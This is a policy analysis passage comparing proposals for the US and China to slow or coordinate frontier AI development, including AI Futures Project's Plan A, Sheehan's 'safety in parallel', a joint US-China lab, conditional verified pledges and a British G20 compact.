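Amodei's three steps start with the companies and end with foreign governments. To turn a promise among companies into law, developers need a shared way to measure danger, protection from competition law, and a government willing to adopt their agreement. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes how companies could build up such a promise. Outside assessors would estimate every company's risk in the same way. Once the companies trusted the estimates, one could lower its risk a little and see whether the others did the same. The project calls this very fragile, because if one company went back to racing, the others could follow.

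Biologists once followed this order successfully. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they all did. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. But the biologists gave up little income during those seven months, and the government paid for much of their work. AI developers would have to stop making the products they sell, and the US government has no grants to withhold from them.

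This order fails if a company abandons the promise before the government adopts it, or if the government never adopts it. It also brings China in last, so Beijing would have to accept standards that American companies had written.

### Washington first

A government could instead start with its own developers. On 5 August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four rules for doing this, and it suggests starting with the simplest.

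| Rule | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could still store up training data and find cheaper ways to run models |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | It slows the early stages more than the later, more dangerous ones |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help build new ones | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
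| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's monthly risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, with a limit of, say, 1% | It relies on judgements that companies or officials could distort |

The second rule requires companies to publish their safety research so that regulators do not have to judge which research is really about safety. A company that used its 25% to make models more capable would give the results to its competitors. Those competitors include DeepSeek, so a purely American rule would also give China any capabilities research published as safety research.

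The proposed risk limit shows the project's view of how dangerous the race is. For illustration, the project assumes that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% chance of a takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total risk reaches about 42% after 18 months, the assumed length of the most dangerous stage at full speed. If pacing stretched that stage to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company's limit would have to be below 0.6% a month.

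The project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and using American discoveries. In Gan's illustrative model, a leader also has 12 months to pause alone. Washington could tighten its rules if Beijing adopted similar ones during that time, or relax them if Beijing sped up. The project also says that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a foreign intelligence service, so if they raced to build a very powerful model, China might obtain it soon afterwards.

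American rules would not require foreign consent, but they might need approval from Congress. The AI Futures Project believes the government could impose a pause almost immediately, although it accepts that some of its proposals may require legislation. A reader objected on its blog that no existing statute mentions shares of computing power, training runs or limits on capability. The bigger weakness is that if China has not joined after a year, Washington must either speed up again with a smaller lead than it had or accept falling behind.

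Beijing could also go first, and it has more power over its developers than Washington has over its own. But China is behind, so stopping alone would lengthen the American lead without removing the danger from American models.

### Both governments first

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, presents a recommendation called Plan A as a story about the next 14 years. In the story, the US and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The dates and steps below come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and an interview, presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

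| Time | What the two governments do |
|---|---|
| 2028 or 2029 | After several alarming advances in AI, a US president proposes joint regulation and China agrees |
| Soon afterwards | They declare their data centres, stop all training of new models and negotiate |
| Before training resumes | They move almost all AI chips to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors may inspect in the other country |
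| Early 2030s | They let developers train again, below a limit on capability that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use it to study how to make stronger systems safe |
| 2040 | They allow superintelligence, if the safety problem is solved; if not, the pause continues |

Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the other's companies were doing. Developers would publish nearly all their research, so that outsiders could see unsafe work and other companies could catch up. Kokotajlo imagines ongoing coordination rather than a one-time treaty. He compares the plan to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly although they distrusted and spied on each other.

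The plan assumes that both countries will try to cheat. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Checking would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop, while Scher and colleagues cite two to five years for devices able to resist a determined state.

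Data centres built during the slowdown would shorten the response window, as in Gan's model. Plan A therefore provides for destroying them if the deal breaks down, but someone would have to do that during a crisis.

The project thinks China would agree because it shares American fears and, being behind, would gain from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level. McGuire thinks Beijing still hopes to win, which would make it less willing to agree. A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block enforcement. Plan A would be less vulnerable to this than a trade agreement, because it relies on inspectors and the threat of renewed racing instead of courts.

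Plan A's authors do not expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites individual estimates of 3–15%, and the authors' estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Even if the chance of a deal were 20%, the chance of one that lasted ten years without collapse or serious damage would be only about 10%. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change that the policy depends on.

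Timing is an even bigger problem. In late July, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so a president who waited until 2029 might already be too late. In November the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Less than three weeks after publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo was recommending a different order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it.

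The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues would also start with the two governments, but it would halt development until researchers knew how to continue safely, with no target date.

### Safety in parallel

If the two countries cannot agree on limits, they could still help each other make AI safer. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would reduce risks for its own protection, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange limited information through official talks and meetings of private experts. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the approach would not depend on them.

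American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control, while Chinese officials have more experience registering and testing models without greatly slowing the industry. Some tests would teach a rival how to build the dangerous ability they test for, so officials would have to choose carefully what to share. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he would probably want even an adversary to use. If AI capability doubles every four months, as McGuire estimates, a 2% gain equals three to four days of progress.

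Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe a Chinese counterpart who says Beijing takes a danger seriously. But detailed questions about tests would soon show whether Beijing had thought about the danger. This could correct each government's assumption that the other is ignoring safety altogether, an assumption that encourages racing.

The plan depends on both governments wanting safer AI for their own reasons, so Sheehan would leave the talks if China offered safety work in return for looser chip controls. The plan's main limitation is that it doesn't require either country to slow down. If a race is dangerous mainly because companies have too little time, better tests will reveal more problems without giving anyone longer to fix them. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

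### A few dangers, or one laboratory

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, want Washington and Beijing to cooperate against catastrophic risks and compete over everything else. These risks are AI that helps with cyber or biological attacks, and AI that escapes human control. They want Washington to assure the Communist Party that it does not plan to use AI to threaten the party's rule, because a frightened party might cut corners on safety or act against Taiwan. They also thought Trump's interest in making deals could make such cooperation easier. The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding have since partly supported that prediction. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes a similarly narrow next step, an official dialogue on military AI that builds on the Lima statement.

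Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the Senate had not approved it, partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the experiment, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. The two governments then agreed on stricter checks, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The AI equivalent might be a joint trial of power meters in one American and one Chinese data centre, before either government promised any limit.

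Cooperation is hard to confine to a narrow area, because the same general-purpose model can be used to design a vaccine, help a terrorist or write a company's software. A serious rule on biological weapons would also restrict which open-weight models Alibaba could publish, and publishing them is one of the main ways Chinese developers compete.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose removing the competition instead, by merging a leading laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and funding the merged laboratory to become the best in the world. Both countries would receive each new model at the same time and adapt it to their own laws and values. They would also divide the computing power used to run the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

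A simple promise to share models would not work, because a country could secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib expect the joint laboratory to prevent this by having the most talent and money. But each country could take the joint model, the best in the world, and secretly improve it. The equal division of computing power would also require the United States to give up 45% of its own if it has ten times as much as China.

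### A promise with a trigger

Two governments that both say "we will if they will" can still wait for each other indefinitely, unless they say what evidence would count. Suppose developers in both countries use 40% of their computing power for customers and 60% to build new models. Congress passes a law that raises the customers' share to 70%, by ten percentage points a month for three months. The law takes effect only after the president certifies that

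- China has published an order with the same limits and dates;
- China has declared every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips;
- American inspectors have compared the chips and electricity use at those sites with the declaration; and
- equipment that records how the chips are used has worked at every site for 30 days.

China's order sets the same conditions for American data centres. Both limits take effect on the same day, and either government may drop its own limit if the other bars inspectors for a week.

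With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a side that makes the conditional promise gets 3 if the other side also makes it and 1 if the other side refuses. A side that refuses gets 1 either way. A government therefore loses nothing by making the promise, even if it expects the other to refuse.

This assumes that inspectors catch every breach. If they miss a breach with probability *q*, a government that cheats gets 5 if missed and 1 if caught, or 1 + 4*q* on average. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so it remains the better choice as long as inspectors miss fewer than half of all breaches. The monthly steps also limit how much one government can lose if the other cheats. If China cheated in the first month and inspectors discovered it at the end, the United States would have given up a sixth of its development work for that month, or about five days' worth. If the law had gone straight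 to 70%, the United States would have lost half a month's work.

President John F. Kennedy made a promise of this kind on 10 June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Such tests spread radioactive dust that American aircraft could collect, so he would soon have known if the Soviet Union had resumed testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on these tests eight weeks later. Years of earlier negotiations also contributed to the ban, as did the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the American and Soviet governments. AI training produces no such dust to detect, so the conditions in the example include inspectors.

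A company that published such terms would take a greater legal risk than a government. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with analysts to tell its only rival how the two companies could end a price war. The FTC treated the offer itself as unlawful, although the rival had not accepted it.

A conditional offer would also improve the plan to start with American rules. Washington could slow its own developers for no longer than its lead over China would cover, and state in the same law what China would have to do for the limits to continue. Beijing would then have a deadline and a list of conditions instead of a general invitation. But the conditions could not require China to stay behind, or Beijing would have little reason to meet them.

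### Countries and users without a vote

Most governments would have little or no say in these arrangements. Business Standard's *An AI compact* (2025) cites a UN finding that seven countries take part in all the main international initiatives on AI governance, while more than 100 take part in none. In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, other states become observers with almost no vote. If they follow the rules, they get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI.

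That underestimates the other countries. *MAD problem* puts the American and Chinese share of the world's frontier computing power at 90%. If the remaining 10% stayed outside the deal, it would be almost seven times as large as the 1.5% that *Plan A* estimates the two countries could hide. Washington could reach some of those chips through the American companies that own them, but it would need the host governments' cooperation for the rest. Developers outside both countries, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, could also gain customers and engineers during a long pause. They are far behind now, but a ten-year slowdown would give them time to catch up.

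A ban on new open-weight models could hurt people who already rely on them. If Beijing imposed one, a hospital in Kenya that runs a Chinese model on its own computers could keep its copy but would get no better version. It might then have to pay an American company and send patients' data abroad. An agreement could reduce this harm by letting developers keep publishing models below an agreed level of danger.

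On 15 November nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, joined the United States in signing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and stopping the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groups. The partners could help Washington track chips, but Beijing would hardly accept them as neutral inspectors.

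Britain wants to bring in more countries through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four principles: humans stay in control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how companies manage those risks, and the public shares the benefits. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), Burnham is modeling his plan on the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for each country to put into practice.

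In 2008 banks were already failing, and no major government wanted them to continue as before. On AI, the Greek news site enikos.gr, relaying a Politico report, describes a two-stage plan in which Britain would first seek technical standards that companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later and would probably meet resistance from Washington, Beijing or both. Trump has already rejected "globalist regulation", and the United States stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit and refused to join its declaration on AI and other subjects, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts.

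The Manchester summit is not until 27 November 2027, and Burnham says the world cannot wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Technical work on safety tests could help sooner. Washington and Beijing may each distrust a test that the other designed, so one from a third country would give them a starting point. The think tank IFP similarly recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology. Britain's close ties to the American laboratories would make Beijing warier of British tests, so Britain would do better to develop them with countries outside the American supply-chain group.

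The table places each proposal on the scale that runs from talking to limits on development.

| Proposal | Furthest step | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies first, then a law | Limits on development | A government adopts the promise before a competitor breaks it |
| American rules first, from the AI Futures Project | Limits on development, at first in one country | China joins before the American lead runs out |
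| Plan A, from the AI Futures Project | Limits on development | Two leaders agree before AI automates AI research |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Limits on development | Washington gives up its lead |
| Safety in parallel, from Sheehan | Shared testing methods, without a duty to use them | Better safety work is enough without more time |
| Narrow cooperation, from Brundage and Werner | Common tests and limits on use | Officials can separate the dangerous uses from the competition |
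| Joint laboratory, from Goldstein and Salib | Each side gives up its separate lead, but development continues | Neither country secretly improves the shared model |
| British G20 compact | Common standards and independent checks | Washington and Beijing both accept rules from a larger group |
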